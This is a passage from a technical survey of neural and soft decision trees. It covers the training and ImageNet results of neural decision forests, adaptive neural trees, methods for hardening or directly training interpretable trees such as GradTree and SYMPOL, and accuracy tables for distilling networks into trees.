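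Two passes over the tree yield all the slopes. The first runs from the root to the leaves and multiplies the routing probabilities to get the path probabilities. The second runs from the leaves to the root and adds the credit of each pair of children to get that of their parent. These credits are all that is needed to compute each node's slope. In a tree of depth 15, the second pass takes 32,767 additions. Adding up the leaves separately for every node would take about fifteen times as many, because each leaf lies below fifteen nodes. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the slopes from the nodes into the network and adjusts its weights.

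An equivalent form of the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{P^i(x)\,p_i(x)\bigl(1-p_i(x)\bigr)\,(q_L - q_R)}{P(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the average probabilities that the leaves on each side give to the right class. It contains the same factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ that lets nodes get stuck in Frosst and Hinton's trees. Kontschieder and colleagues describe no penalty for uneven splits. Their way of updating the leaves removes part of the problem, however, because it does not leave a neglected leaf with poor predictions.

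### Updating the leaves without a step size

Frosst and Hinton adjust the leaves by gradient descent, along with everything else. Kontschieder and colleagues hold the network fixed and recompute the leaf distributions from the training set:

$$Q^\ell_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{Z_\ell} \sum_{x \text{ with label } k} \frac{Q^\ell_k\,P^\ell(x)}{P(k \mid x)} .$$

For each class, the formula adds up the leaf's shares of the credit over all the training images of that class. Dividing by the total, $Z_\ell$, makes the results sum to 1. The formula gives the new distribution directly, so there is no step size to choose. The division also largely offsets a low path probability, so even a leaf that each image reaches with a probability of only 1% gets a sensible distribution.

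Take an invented tree with two leaves, A and B, and three training images.

| Image | Label | Share reaching leaf A | Share reaching leaf B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both leaves start by giving each digit a probability of 0.5, so every prediction is 0.5 and each leaf's share of the credit for an image equals the share of the image that reaches it. Leaf A's credit totals 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for "3" and 0.2 for "8", so its new probability of "3" is 1.5/1.7 = 0.88. Leaf B's credit totals 0.5 for "3" and 0.8 for "8", so its new probability of "3" is 0.5/1.3 = 0.38.

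This first update only counts the labels at each leaf, weighted by path probability. According to Kontschieder and colleagues, the fuzzy trees of Suárez and Lutsko used such counts as their leaf predictions. Further updates improve on these counts because the leaves' predictions are no longer equal. Leaf A now gives "3" a much higher probability than leaf B does, so its share of the credit for image 1 is 95%, although its path probability for that image is only 90%.

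| Updates | Probability of a 3 at leaf A | Probability of a 3 at leaf B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |

In the limit, leaf A always predicts "3" and leaf B always predicts "8". The average loss falls at every update, but the loss on a single image can rise. Between the first and second updates, the predicted probability of the correct digit for image 2 falls from 0.68 to 0.67, because the image is a 3 but 40% of its routing weight goes to leaf B, which is shifting toward "8".

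Kontschieder and colleagues prove in a supplement that an update never raises the average loss. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Let $A_\ell$ be the credit shares before the update, which add up to 1 for each image. For any new leaf distributions $Q$,

$$-\log \sum_\ell A_\ell\, \frac{P^\ell(x)\,Q^\ell_y}{A_\ell} \;\le\; -\sum_\ell A_\ell \log \frac{P^\ell(x)\,Q^\ell_y}{A_\ell} .$$

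The left side is the loss, since the $A_\ell$ cancel. The right side is an upper bound that equals the loss at the old distributions. The bound is much easier to minimise than the loss because it is a sum with a separate part for each leaf, and the update formula gives its exact minimum. The new loss is therefore at most the bound at the new distributions, which is at most the bound at the old ones, which equals the old loss.

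The proof also shows that the bound falls by the average over the training set of $Z_\ell$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much leaf $\ell$'s distribution has changed. In the example, the first update lowers the bound by 0.20 and the loss itself by 0.28. The loss stays the same only if the update changes nothing. Because the loss is convex in the leaf probabilities, it has no false minima where repeated updates could get stuck.

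Jordan and Jacobs had used the same reasoning for their tree of experts, under the name EM algorithm. In *Label Distribution Learning Forests* (2017), Shen, Zhao and colleagues identify the leaf update as a case of variational bounding, the general method of minimising a function through a series of upper bounds. This let them extend the update from single labels to targets that are distributions, such as the spread of viewers' ratings for a film. *Deep Differentiable Random Forests for Age Estimation* (2019) derives the original update in the same way.

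The guarantee holds only while the routing stays fixed, and only for the images in the sum. At the start of each epoch, or full pass through the training data, training resets every leaf to equal probabilities and applies the update about 20 times. It then holds the leaves fixed and adjusts the network in small batches. Kontschieder and colleagues use the whole training set to estimate the leaves because a badly estimated leaf makes the predictions much worse.

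Li and colleagues point out that alternation slows training because each epoch goes through the data twice, and that a later design avoids this by updating the leaves after every batch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found that trees with separately updated leaves were more accurate than trees that learned their leaves by backpropagation, which supports the choice Kontschieder and colleagues made. But the results depended heavily on the random starting weights, and trees whose leaves contained small classifiers were more accurate than both.

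### One tree per batch

A forest has several trees that share the same network. For each batch, Kontschieder and colleagues pick one tree at random and train the network only through that tree. This saves computation, and they compare it to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one part.

Shen and colleagues tested this rule on predicting film ratings and estimating people's ages from photographs. With the random choice, their forests did worse than a single tree. When they trained all the trees together, adding trees improved the results, but the gains soon became small. On the film data, the divergence between predicted and actual ratings was 0.071 with 20 trees and 0.070 with 100.

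The test may be somewhat unfair to the random choice, because each tree in a forest of ten takes part in only a tenth of the batches and so needs about ten times as many for the same amount of training. Shen and colleagues trained for at most 25,000 batches by default, and they do not mention raising that limit for the random choice. Their forests also trained on distributions instead of single labels. Still, the result makes it doubtful that updating one tree at a time helps accuracy the way dropout does.

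### The results of 2015

Kontschieder and colleagues first tested soft forests without a deep network, comparing them with alternating decision forests on five standard data sets. Alternating decision forests grow hard trees while tracking the error of the whole forest. The soft forests had lower average error on four of the five data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on three. On the MNIST digits they were slightly worse, with 2.8% error against 2.71%.

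The deep version did much better on the same digits. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, had an error of 0.9% with its usual softmax layer and 0.7% when 10 trees of depth 5 replaced that layer. Most of the improvement over the shallow forest's 2.8% came from the learned features, since the network reached 0.9% without trees. The trees account for at most the last 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. Even that gain is uncertain, because Kontschieder and colleagues report no repeated runs. Tanno and colleagues also later got 0.82% from LeNet-5 with a softmax layer by training it differently.

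Neural decision forests drew attention for their results on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class is not among the model's five most probable answers. Kontschieder and colleagues started from GoogLeNet, then one of the leading networks, and added a few connections between its layers. On the 50,000 validation images, the modified network had a top-5 error of 10.02% with softmax layers and 7.84% with forests. Both figures are for one model given a single crop of each image. Seven of the forest models together reached 6.38%, slightly better than the 6.67% that seven GoogLeNets had achieved by averaging over 144 crops per image.

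GoogLeNet has three softmax layers, one at the end and two partway up that help train the lower layers. Kontschieder and colleagues replaced each with 10 trees of depth 15. Together, the 30 trees have 983,010 split nodes and 983,040 leaves. Each split node has a weight for each of 500 randomly chosen features, which makes about 490 million weights. Each leaf stores a probability for every class, which adds about 983 million probabilities. The softmax layer at the end of the original GoogLeNet has about one million weights. Nobody could read a model of this size node by node, even if each feature had a clear meaning.

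### Whether the forests caused the gain

Kontschieder and colleagues credit the forests for the improvement on ImageNet, arguing that the forests are the only difference in architecture between the two models. The 2.18-point drop in error amounts to about 1,090 validation images, far too many to be due to chance. But the models also differed in how they were trained and how they made predictions.

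The baseline trained on batches of 50 images and the forest model on batches of 100,000, so one pass through ImageNet gives the baseline about 24,000 updates and the forest model 12. Over its 1,000 epochs, the forest model made about 12,000 updates, fewer than the baseline made in a single epoch, but each update used 2,000 times as many images. The paper and its supplement do not report how many epochs the baseline trained for. The supplement states that the baseline's images were reduced to 100 by 100 pixels but gives no size for the forest model's. Without a baseline trained with the same batch size and number of epochs, it is hard to tell which model these differences favored.

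The leaf updates also differed from the published algorithm. To save time, Kontschieder and colleagues recomputed the leaves of only the tree they had picked for the current batch, using only the images in that batch. They suggest that this also reduced overfitting. If so, part of the gain came from the training procedure rather than the trees themselves.

The forest model also averages the predictions of three forests at different depths of the network. This average gave the 7.84% error, which was lower than that of any single forest. The forest nearest the input had an error 1.34 points higher than the last one. GoogLeNet normally predicts from its final softmax layer only, and Kontschieder and colleagues give no figure for the average of the baseline's three softmax layers. Averaging classifiers usually reduces error whatever their type, so some of the gain may not come from using trees.

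Later experiments with other networks gave mixed results. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, trained a neural decision forest on ResNet18, a newer image network, and compared it with the same network without trees. The test datasets included CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet, which has 200.

| Data set | Classes | Accuracy of plain ResNet18 | Accuracy with a neural decision forest |
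|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 67.18% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 44.56% |

The forest lowered accuracy on all three, and the drop grew with the number of classes. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may have tuned the forest less carefully than its inventors would have. Tree size could also matter. A forest can only blend the fixed distributions at its leaves, and Li and colleagues note that such trees need at least as many leaves as classes. The ImageNet trees met this minimum, with more than 30 leaves per class, but very deep trees are hard to train. In Shen and colleagues' tests on film ratings, a single tree of depth 18 had an error of 0.116, compared with 0.083 for one of depth 9.

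Putting a tree on top of a network does not have to lower accuracy. Wan and colleagues' own method arranges the classes in a tree according to the weights of the network's last layer, with one leaf for each class. With ResNet18, its accuracy was within 0.15 percentage points of the plain network's on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues report that their forest, built on a network designed for faces, estimated age with an average error of 2.24 years, compared with 2.42 for an earlier method on the same network. Trees may suit age estimation because a blend of leaves can represent a spread of plausible ages.

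The 2015 experiments show that a network and a very large forest can be trained together and reach an accuracy that was excellent for the time, but not how much of that accuracy came from the trees. The results above do not show that forests generally classify better than a softmax layer.

### Trees that transform the data

A neural decision forest does nearly all its computation in the network, before the first split. Ioannou, Robertson, Kontschieder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision Forests, Convolutional Networks and the Models in-Between* that the model therefore needs at least as much computation as the original network. They proposed conditional networks, in which the layers divide into branches. In a small experiment, they split the last layer of an image network into several routes and used only the most probable ones for each image. This cut computation to a quarter while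 raising the error by less than one percentage point.

Tanno and colleagues extended the idea with adaptive neural trees, which have three kinds of parts. Routers at the inner nodes produce routing probabilities, as in any soft tree, but each can be a small convolutional network. Transformers on the edges change the data on its way to the next node, for example with a convolutional layer. They are unrelated to the transformer networks used in language models. Solvers at the leaves make the predictions, usually with a linear classifier. Every path from root to leaf is thus a neural network, and paths share layers until they separate.

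Many earlier designs are special cases of this model. Without transformers, and with a fixed distribution at each leaf, it is a soft decision tree like Frosst and Hinton's. In a neural decision forest, each tree has the whole network as one very large transformer before the root, and no transformers further down.

The trees in Kontschieder and colleagues' forests have a fixed depth, while an adaptive neural tree grows. The procedure goes through the leaves level by level and considers three options at each:

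- split the leaf, by adding a router and two new solvers;
- deepen the path, by adding a transformer above the leaf and a new solver;
- leave the leaf as it is.

It tries out the split and the deeper path separately, training only the new parts each time. It then keeps whichever has the lower loss on held-out data, if that loss is the lowest so far. Growth stops when no change lowers the loss further. Choosing one step at a time can lead to poor early splits, as in CART, so a final phase trains all the parts together. On CIFAR-10, this phase first lowered accuracy and then raised it above its earlier peak.

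The most accurate single tree on MNIST reached 99.36% accuracy with about 101,000 parameters, slightly better than the 99.30% of Kontschieder and colleagues' forest, which has 545,000. On CIFAR-10, the best tree trained from scratch reached 91.69%. Starting from the weights of a trained network raised this to 93.28%, close to the 93.57% of ResNet-110, a 110-layer network of the time. DenseNet, a much larger network, had already reached 96.26%.

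Tanno and colleagues also grew trees without routers, which are ordinary networks with one path, and trees without transformers, which are soft trees applied to the raw input.

| Version | Error on MNIST | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full adaptive neural tree | 0.64% | 8.31% |
| No routers | 0.74% | 9.29% |
| No transformers | 3.18% | 39.29% |

Both parts help, but the transformers help far more than the routers. Removing the transformers multiplies the error by about five on each data set, while removing the routers adds 0.1 points on MNIST and one point on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data matters more when the model has to be small. One tree used about 8,000 parameters per image on MNIST, roughly as many as a linear classifier, and had an error of 1.68%. A single path from that tree, widened to the same number of parameters, had an error of 3.55%. On small samples of CIFAR-10, the trees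 also beat a standard convolutional network by up to 13 points, because they grew only as large as the data justified.

Li and colleagues found less benefit from branching. On CIFAR-10, they trained large trees with classifiers at the leaves and pruned the branches that few images used. Often only one path remained, which is an ordinary network, and this was the most accurate model in their comparison. They used a different procedure from Tanno and colleagues, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Both suggest that, on ordinary image classification, learning features contributes far more to accuracy than routing does.

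Learned features also make a tree harder to explain. Li and colleagues argue that a tree on top of a network explains only the last stage of a decision, because the steps from pixels to features remain hidden. A reader might learn that a node sends an image left when feature 212 is high, but would still need to know what feature 212 means. Adaptive neural trees add more hidden steps between the nodes and at the leaves.

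### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The softmax layer is still the usual way to end a network, but researchers use neural decision forests and their relatives for particular purposes. They are easy to try because the programming library Keras includes a worked example on US census data, *Classification with Neural Decision Forests* (Salama, 2021).

Soft trees are appealing in medicine because they consist of adjustable weights, which institutions can combine without sharing patients' data. Montalvo, Requena and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants*, simulated a group of hospitals and laboratories training a shared model this way. Each institution trains a copy on its own records and sends only the weights to a central server, which combines them. This doesn't work for ordinary hard trees because they have no common set of weights to average.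 The soft forests, with between 3 and 15 trees, were about as good as a simple neural network at telling harmful genetic variants from harmless ones. Both were comparable to random forests trained on all the data in one place. For one type of variant, the soft forests' performance fell more than the networks' when an institution dropped out.

*On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025) puts soft trees on top of a deep network to recognise when an image or text belongs to a class missing from the labelled training data. It changes the training objective to account for the unknown class.

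*Statistical Arbitrage in Options Markets by Graph Learning and Synthetic Long Positions* (2025) builds a trading model around neural oblivious decision ensembles, a variant in which all nodes at the same depth share one test. A tree of depth 15 needs 15 tests instead of 32,767. The model stacks these trees in layers, as a neural network stacks neurons.

A single soft tree can also explain another model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses one as the simple local model in LIME, the method by Ribeiro and colleagues. A network with two hidden layers can reproduce any hard tree, with the first layer carrying out the tests and the second identifying the leaf they lead to. The paper replaces the hard steps in that network with smooth ones and says the result keeps the interpretability of an ordinary decision tree.

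## The case that only a hard tree can be read

Critics of soft trees dispute the idea that a tree stays interpretable after smooth steps replace its hard ones.

### Two separate objections

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) name two drawbacks of Suárez and Lutsko's original soft tree: each node tests a weighted sum of features instead of a single feature, and the sigmoid gives a gradual transition instead of a decision.

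Soft routing and weighted sums can occur separately, and not all critics object to both. In *Convex Polytope Trees*, Armandpour and Zhou (2020) regard weighted sums as readable but consider most probabilistic trees uninterpretable, because soft routing lets several leaves contribute to each prediction.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) adds that soft routing changes what a leaf means. A hard tree rejects every applicant who reaches a leaf marked "reject", whereas a soft tree combines that leaf's output with those of other leaves, using weights that differ from one applicant to the next.

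Frosst and Hinton respond by predicting from the most probable leaf alone. Marton objects that this makes only individual predictions easier to interpret, not the tree as a whole. The earlier made-up tree for digits supports the objection. Its most probable leaf is C, with probability 0.38 against 0.33 for leaf A. If the left node sent the image to C with probability 0.60 instead of 0.95, C would drop to 0.24 and A would give the prediction, although nothing on the path to A had changed. In a hard tree, the tests on the path to a leaf define exactly which inputs end there, but here the outcome also depends on tests in other branches.

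### Hardening: one feature per node

Silva and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They train a soft tree to choose the actions and then convert it into an ordinary decision tree:

1. At each inner node, find the feature with the largest weight. Set that weight to 1 and the others to 0.
2. Divide the node's threshold by the original weight, so that it applies to the feature's own values.
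3. Replace the sigmoid with a yes-or-no comparison between the feature and the new threshold.
4. At each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

The printed formula in step 1 picks the largest signed weight, so at a node with weights of 0.1 and −3 it would keep the feature weighted 0.1, which hardly matters. It makes more sense to pick the weight with the largest absolute value. If that weight is negative, the comparison must also be reversed, as Pace and colleagues note when they apply the same procedure to their trees of doctors' decisions.

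Take an invented node from a soft tree for credit applications, with each feature in standard deviations from the average customer:

$$z = 2\,x_{\text{balance}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{income}} + x_{\text{age}} - x_{\text{debt}} - 1 .$$

A positive score favours the right branch. Balance has the largest weight, so the hardened node tests whether balance exceeds 1/2 = 0.5. For a customer with a balance of 0.7, an income of −0.6, an age of −0.4 and a debt of 0.2, the full score is 1.4 − 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 1 = −1.1.

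| Version of the node | Test | Where the customer goes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Sigmoid of the full score | 25% right, 75% left |
| Hard, all four features | Is the full score above 0? | Left |
| Hard, one feature | Is balance above 0.5? | Right |

The one-feature test in effect treats every customer as average in income, age and debt. This customer is younger than average, earns less and has slightly more debt, which together lower the score by 1.5 and reverse the decision. Such reversals need not be rare, because if the four features vary independently, the three that hardening drops account for 52% of the variance in the score.

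Hardening can discard more when a node weighs more features, and Pace and colleagues report that the approximation gets worse as the number of features grows. Hardening would reduce a filter over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to a test of one pixel. The choice of feature also depends on units, since a balance in thousands of dollars gets a weight 1,000 times as large as it would in dollars. The features therefore need a common scale before training.

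Pace and colleagues reduce the damage from hardening by moving the other features into the threshold. Their trees predict a patient's measurements at the next visit and use those predictions in place of the values that hardening would ignore. In the credit example, accurate predictions of income, age and debt would raise the balance threshold from 0.5 to 1.25, and the customer would go left, as in the full test. But the threshold then varies between people and between visits, so no single printed tree covers everyone.

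Hardening can also produce tests that make no sense. Pace and colleagues found thresholds outside a feature's possible range, which leave one branch empty, and paths with contradictory conditions, such as requiring brain volume on the last scan to be low and then not low. This does no harm in a soft tree, because every patient goes partly down both branches and each node weighs other measurements too. These branches are useless in the hardened tree, so Pace and colleagues prune them.

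A more thorough remedy is to prepare the tree for hardening while training it. Pace and colleagues use L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them towards zero. Raising the penalty gradually lets the tree use many features early on and end up close to one feature per node, so hardening changes it little.

### Freezing: hard decisions on weighted sums

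A milder conversion, called freezing in the work on bridge maintenance, keeps all the weights and makes only the decision abrupt. Multiplying the customer's score of −1.1 by 10 before applying the sigmoid reduces the share that goes right from 25% to 0.002%. Multiplying by 10 never changes a score's sign, so freezing a finished tree sends every input down its greedy path. If the soft tree made its predictions by averaging, freezing will change some of them.

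Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, harden the splits in stages during training so that the weights can adapt. They first train the tree with a small multiplier, then use the result as the starting point for training with a larger one. Starting with a large multiplier would make the gradients too small for gradient descent to work well. For the customer above, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.19 with a multiplier of 1 and only 0.0002 with a multiplier of 10.

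After each stage, Mao and Cao recompute the leaf values from the examples that land in each leaf under hard splits, because the values learned during soft training suit a blend of leaves, while a hard tree predicts from only one. They then measure the hard tree's error and keep the version with the lowest error across all stages.

Small departures from a hard split also add up along a path. If each of 12 nodes sends an example the right way with probability 0.99, only 89% of its weight reaches the intended leaf. To correct for this, Mao and Cao go back through the tree and retrain one subtree at a time while holding the rest fixed.

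Freezing deals with the objection to soft routing but not with the objection to weighted sums. Armandpour and Zhou, who also train with soft splits and apply hard ones afterwards, go further in the other direction and make each node more complex. Each of their nodes is a committee whose members each apply a weighted sum, and the committee votes "yes" if any member does. During training, the probability of a "yes" is

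$$P(\text{yes}) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 + e^{\beta_i \cdot x}\bigr)^{-r_i},$$

where $\beta_i$ holds the weights of member $i$ and $r_i$ controls that member's influence. With one member and $r_1 = 1$, this is the ordinary sigmoid node. With several, the "no" region is a convex shape with flat sides, up to one per member.

Armandpour and Zhou argue that a node combining several linear classifiers with an "or" rule remains interpretable, because linear classifiers and "or" rules are both widely accepted as interpretable. They also want smaller trees, since a very large tree is hard to read even if its tests are simple. But a reader who struggles with one weighted sum is unlikely to find several combined sums easier.

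### Training a hard tree from the start

Hardening or freezing a trained soft tree produces a second model, the hard tree that people read. If the soft tree stays in use, the hard tree describes it only approximately. Using the hard tree instead makes the description exact, but the hard tree may perform much worse because gradient descent optimised the soft one. In their work on reinforcement learning, Marton and colleagues call this mismatch information loss and argue for training the hard tree directly.

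According to Marton's survey, most earlier gradient methods kept either soft routing or oblique splits. The deep neural decision tree, a 2018 design, tests single features, but it divides every feature into intervals and creates a leaf for every combination of intervals. With two intervals per feature, 12 features require 4,096 leaves.

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *GradTree*, train a hard, axis-aligned tree by gradient descent. To let a node change its feature in small steps, GradTree uses a dense representation, in which each node stores an adjustable score and a separate threshold for every feature. A function called entmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It resembles softmax but can set some weights to exactly zero. An invented node might then look like this for the same customer:

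| Feature | Weight in the choice | Stored threshold | Customer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Debt | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The forward pass, which computes the prediction, sets the largest weight to 1 and the rest to 0, so the node tests only balance. The customer's balance is 0.2 above the threshold. The sigmoid turns this into 0.55, and the program rounds that to 1, which sends the customer to the right branch. Every other node also outputs 0 or 1, so multiplying the results along each path gives 1 for a single leaf and 0 for all the others.

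The backward pass uses slopes to compute the corrections, but rounding and choosing the largest weight both have a slope of zero almost everywhere. GradTree uses the straight-through operator, which treats the output of these two steps as equal to their input during the backward pass. The sigmoid's slope then replaces the zero slope of the rounding. At an output of 0.55, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25, close to its maximum, and it shrinks for customers further from the threshold.

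Suppose the customer should have gone left. The correction raises the threshold for balance, which makes similar customers less likely to go right. It also changes the choice of feature. The slope for each feature is 0.25 times the difference between the customer's value and the stored threshold. This gives 0.05 for balance, −0.10 for income, −0.17 for age and 0.05 for debt. Training therefore shifts weight from balance and debt to income and age, whose thresholds would have sent this customer left.

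If income overtakes balance, the node starts testing income against the threshold already stored for it. Each feature needs its own threshold, because a cut-off that suits a bank balance is meaningless for an age. Training does not update the thresholds of unused features, so they are unchanged if the node later returns to those features.

The displayed tree is identical to the trained one because the forward pass uses only the hard tree, in which each node tests one feature and each input reaches one leaf. Training measures the error of that tree. The program prints each node's chosen feature and threshold and omits the others, which don't affect predictions. The smooth quantities only determine how the tree changes between training steps.

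Pruning can introduce a small difference. GradTree removes branches that no training example reaches, and a new input might have gone down one of them. SYMPOL, the version of GradTree that Marton and colleagues built for reinforcement learning, removes only tests whose outcome is already certain, so its pruning cannot change a decision. For example, if an earlier test has shown that a value is at most 0.5, a later test of whether it is at most 0.6 is redundant.

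Reinforcement learning makes a hard tree more difficult to train. Changing the test at the root can send most inputs down different paths, and the data change as the program's behaviour changes. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increases the batch size at the same rate. It also shrinks the scores for features and leaf actions slightly at each update, so that early choices can still be reversed. A separate neural network guides training by estimating how promising each situation is, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

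Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. It succeeded every time, but the printed tree showed that it had learned only to follow a wall and avoid lava, not to find the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the program got stuck, as the tree had suggested it would. Retraining with random positions fixed the problem. Other kinds of model failed in the same way, but their users would have needed further tests or tools to find out. The example supports reading the model that actually makes the decisions, although the grid suits a hard tree unusually well, since each test only checks whether a certain object is on a certain square.

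### In defence of soft trees

Axis-aligned splits work best when each feature is meaningful on its own. In a table of credit applications, one column, such as an existing loan, can be enough to decide an application. A single pixel is much less useful for identifying a digit, and shifting the image slightly changes which pixels contain ink. Frosst and Hinton's filters can weigh whole areas of the image at once. Marton acknowledges that tree-based models struggle with images and text. The SYMPOL paper also acknowledges that its method may not be ideal for physical systems, where the right action often depends on several quantities together.

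Even with two features, a tree limited to single-feature tests can be much larger than one with oblique splits. If points are spread evenly over a square and the classes meet along its diagonal, one oblique split separates them perfectly. Approximating the diagonal with a staircase of 25 equal steps takes 49 single-feature tests and still misclassifies 1% of the points. Each test is easier to read than the oblique split, but the whole tree is not. Mao and Cao make a similar argument for oblique trees, noting that a full tree of depth 2 has four rules to understand, while one of depth 8 has 256.

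The dense representation also requires many parameters when there are many features. A GradTree of depth 8 for 784-pixel images would have to learn about 400,000 feature scores and thresholds, twice the number of filter weights in Frosst and Hinton's tree of the same depth. Its final tests would use only 255 features and 255 thresholds. Marton and colleagues report that optimisation becomes harder as the number of features or classes grows.

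The other weakness of direct training is that the straight-through operator gives a biased gradient. More data does not make it converge to the true gradient, and following it does not guarantee a lower error. Marton and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the forward and backward passes and use entmax partly to reduce it. Mao and Cao argue that straight-through methods may miss crucial gradient information and settle on worse trees. A soft tree avoids this problem because its gradient is exact, but hardening later changes the model that was trained.

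Hard routing also brings back the shortage of data in the lower parts of the tree. In a GradTree of depth 8, each example helps train only eight of the 255 inner nodes. Pace and colleagues suggest that sharing every example among all nodes helped their soft trees avoid overfitting on data from a few thousand patients. After hardening, those trees still predicted doctors' decisions somewhat better than a tree built by CART.

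## How much accuracy is lost relative to the teacher

A soft tree is worth reading in place of a network only if its predictions are good enough to use. In 2017 Frosst and Hinton compared trees trained on the true labels alone with trees that also learned from a teacher.

| Data set | Depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
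| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given | unknown |

The last column shows the gain from distillation as a fraction of the accuracy gap between the labels-only tree and the teacher. On MNIST, distillation closes about half the gap between the tree and its teacher, a small convolutional network. All three models are above 94% accuracy, but the distilled tree is still 2.45 points below the network and makes about four times as many mistakes. On the 10,000 test images, the labels-only tree makes 555 errors, the distilled tree 324 and the network 79. On Letter, where the teacher was an ensemble of networks, the distilled tree is 14.9 points less accurate than the teacher and gets almost one letter in five wrong.

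For Connect4, a rough idea of what a network can do comes from Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*. Their networks predicted the winner with 86.62% accuracy in one experiment and 83.22% in another. Against those figures, Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree would be 6.0 or 2.6 points short, and distillation would have closed 25% or 43% of the gap. (Always predicting a win for the first player is right about 66% of the time.)

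Frosst and Hinton report no repeated runs or error bars. Still, the 2.31-point gain on MNIST is too large to be luck in the choice of test images, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. Luck in training is also unlikely to explain it. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) trained five soft trees of a related kind at each depth, and at depth 8 the five trees' MNIST accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points.

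Two public re-implementations support the labels-only figure. *Soft Decision Tree* reports 94.15% accuracy at depth 5 and 94.38% at depth 7, and Ecosyste.ms' *Soft-Decision-Tree* lists another version that reached 92.95% with little tuning. Neither re-implementation tests the gain from distillation.

### Soft targets without soft routing

The distilled trees have an advantage over ordinary ones both because they are trained on soft targets and because they are a more flexible kind of tree. Distilling a network into an ordinary hard tree shows what soft targets contribute by themselves.

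Liu and colleagues did this by turning classification into regression. They recorded the network's raw score for each class on every training example, then used CART to build a tree that predicts all the scores at once. At each node, CART chose the single-feature test that made the scores within each side as similar as possible. A leaf stores the average scores of the training examples that reach it, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained ordinary trees on the labels with two standard splitting criteria. The table shows the better of the two at each depth, except for the trees without a depth limit, which used only one criterion.

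| Data set | Depth limit | Hard tree trained on labels | Distilled hard tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 68.49% | 71.19% | 99.25% |
| MNIST | 8 | 80.07% | 81.25% | 99.25% |
| MNIST | 10 | 84.50% | 86.55% | 99.25% |
| MNIST | none | 87.4% | 88.28% | 99.25% |
| Connect4 | 6 | 68.35% | 69.43% | 86.62% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 67.50% | 70.70% | 86.62% |
| Connect4 | 10 | 70.44% | 73.42% | 86.62% |
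| Connect4 | none | 77.57% | 79.06% | 83.22% |

Liu and colleagues report that student trees beat ordinary trees of equal depth by about 1 to 5 points. The upper end of that range comes from comparing the student with the weaker of the two ordinary trees. Against the stronger one, the gain at depths 6 to 10 is 0.8 to 3.2 points. At depth 10, the students still trail their teachers by 12.7 points on MNIST and 13.2 on Connect4.

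*Rectified Decision Trees* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) keeps CART's usual way of choosing splits but uses softer labels. CART normally calculates the proportion of each class at a node by counting labels. Bai and colleagues instead average a mixture of each example's true label and the teacher's probabilities. This helps most at small nodes. With ten examples and two classes, counting allows only 11 different proportions, so many candidate splits get the same score, whereas averaging probabilities can give them different scores. Bai and colleagues train the teacher on four fifths of the data, use it to label the remaining fifth, and rotate until every example has a label, so that the teacher doesn't label examples it has memorised.

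On MNIST, an ordinary tree reached 87.55% accuracy. Trees distilled from three different networks reached between 88.21% and 88.57%, still 10 to 11 points below their teachers. The teacher's accuracy hardly mattered, since a network with 99.49% accuracy produced a student only 0.3 points better than a network with 98.33% did.

Bai and colleagues also used random forests as teachers on ten data sets from a public repository and repeated the experiments ten times. The effect of distillation varied greatly.

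| Data set | Classes | Hard tree trained on labels | Distilled hard tree | Forest teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of contraceptive | 3 | 48.31% | 55.05% | 55.15% | 99% |
| Census income | 2 | 81.86% | 86.18% | 86.54% | 92% |
| Spoken letters | 26 | 79.83% | 81.40% | 93.68% | 11% |
| Letter | 26 | 85.65% | 86.01% | 91.56% | 6% |

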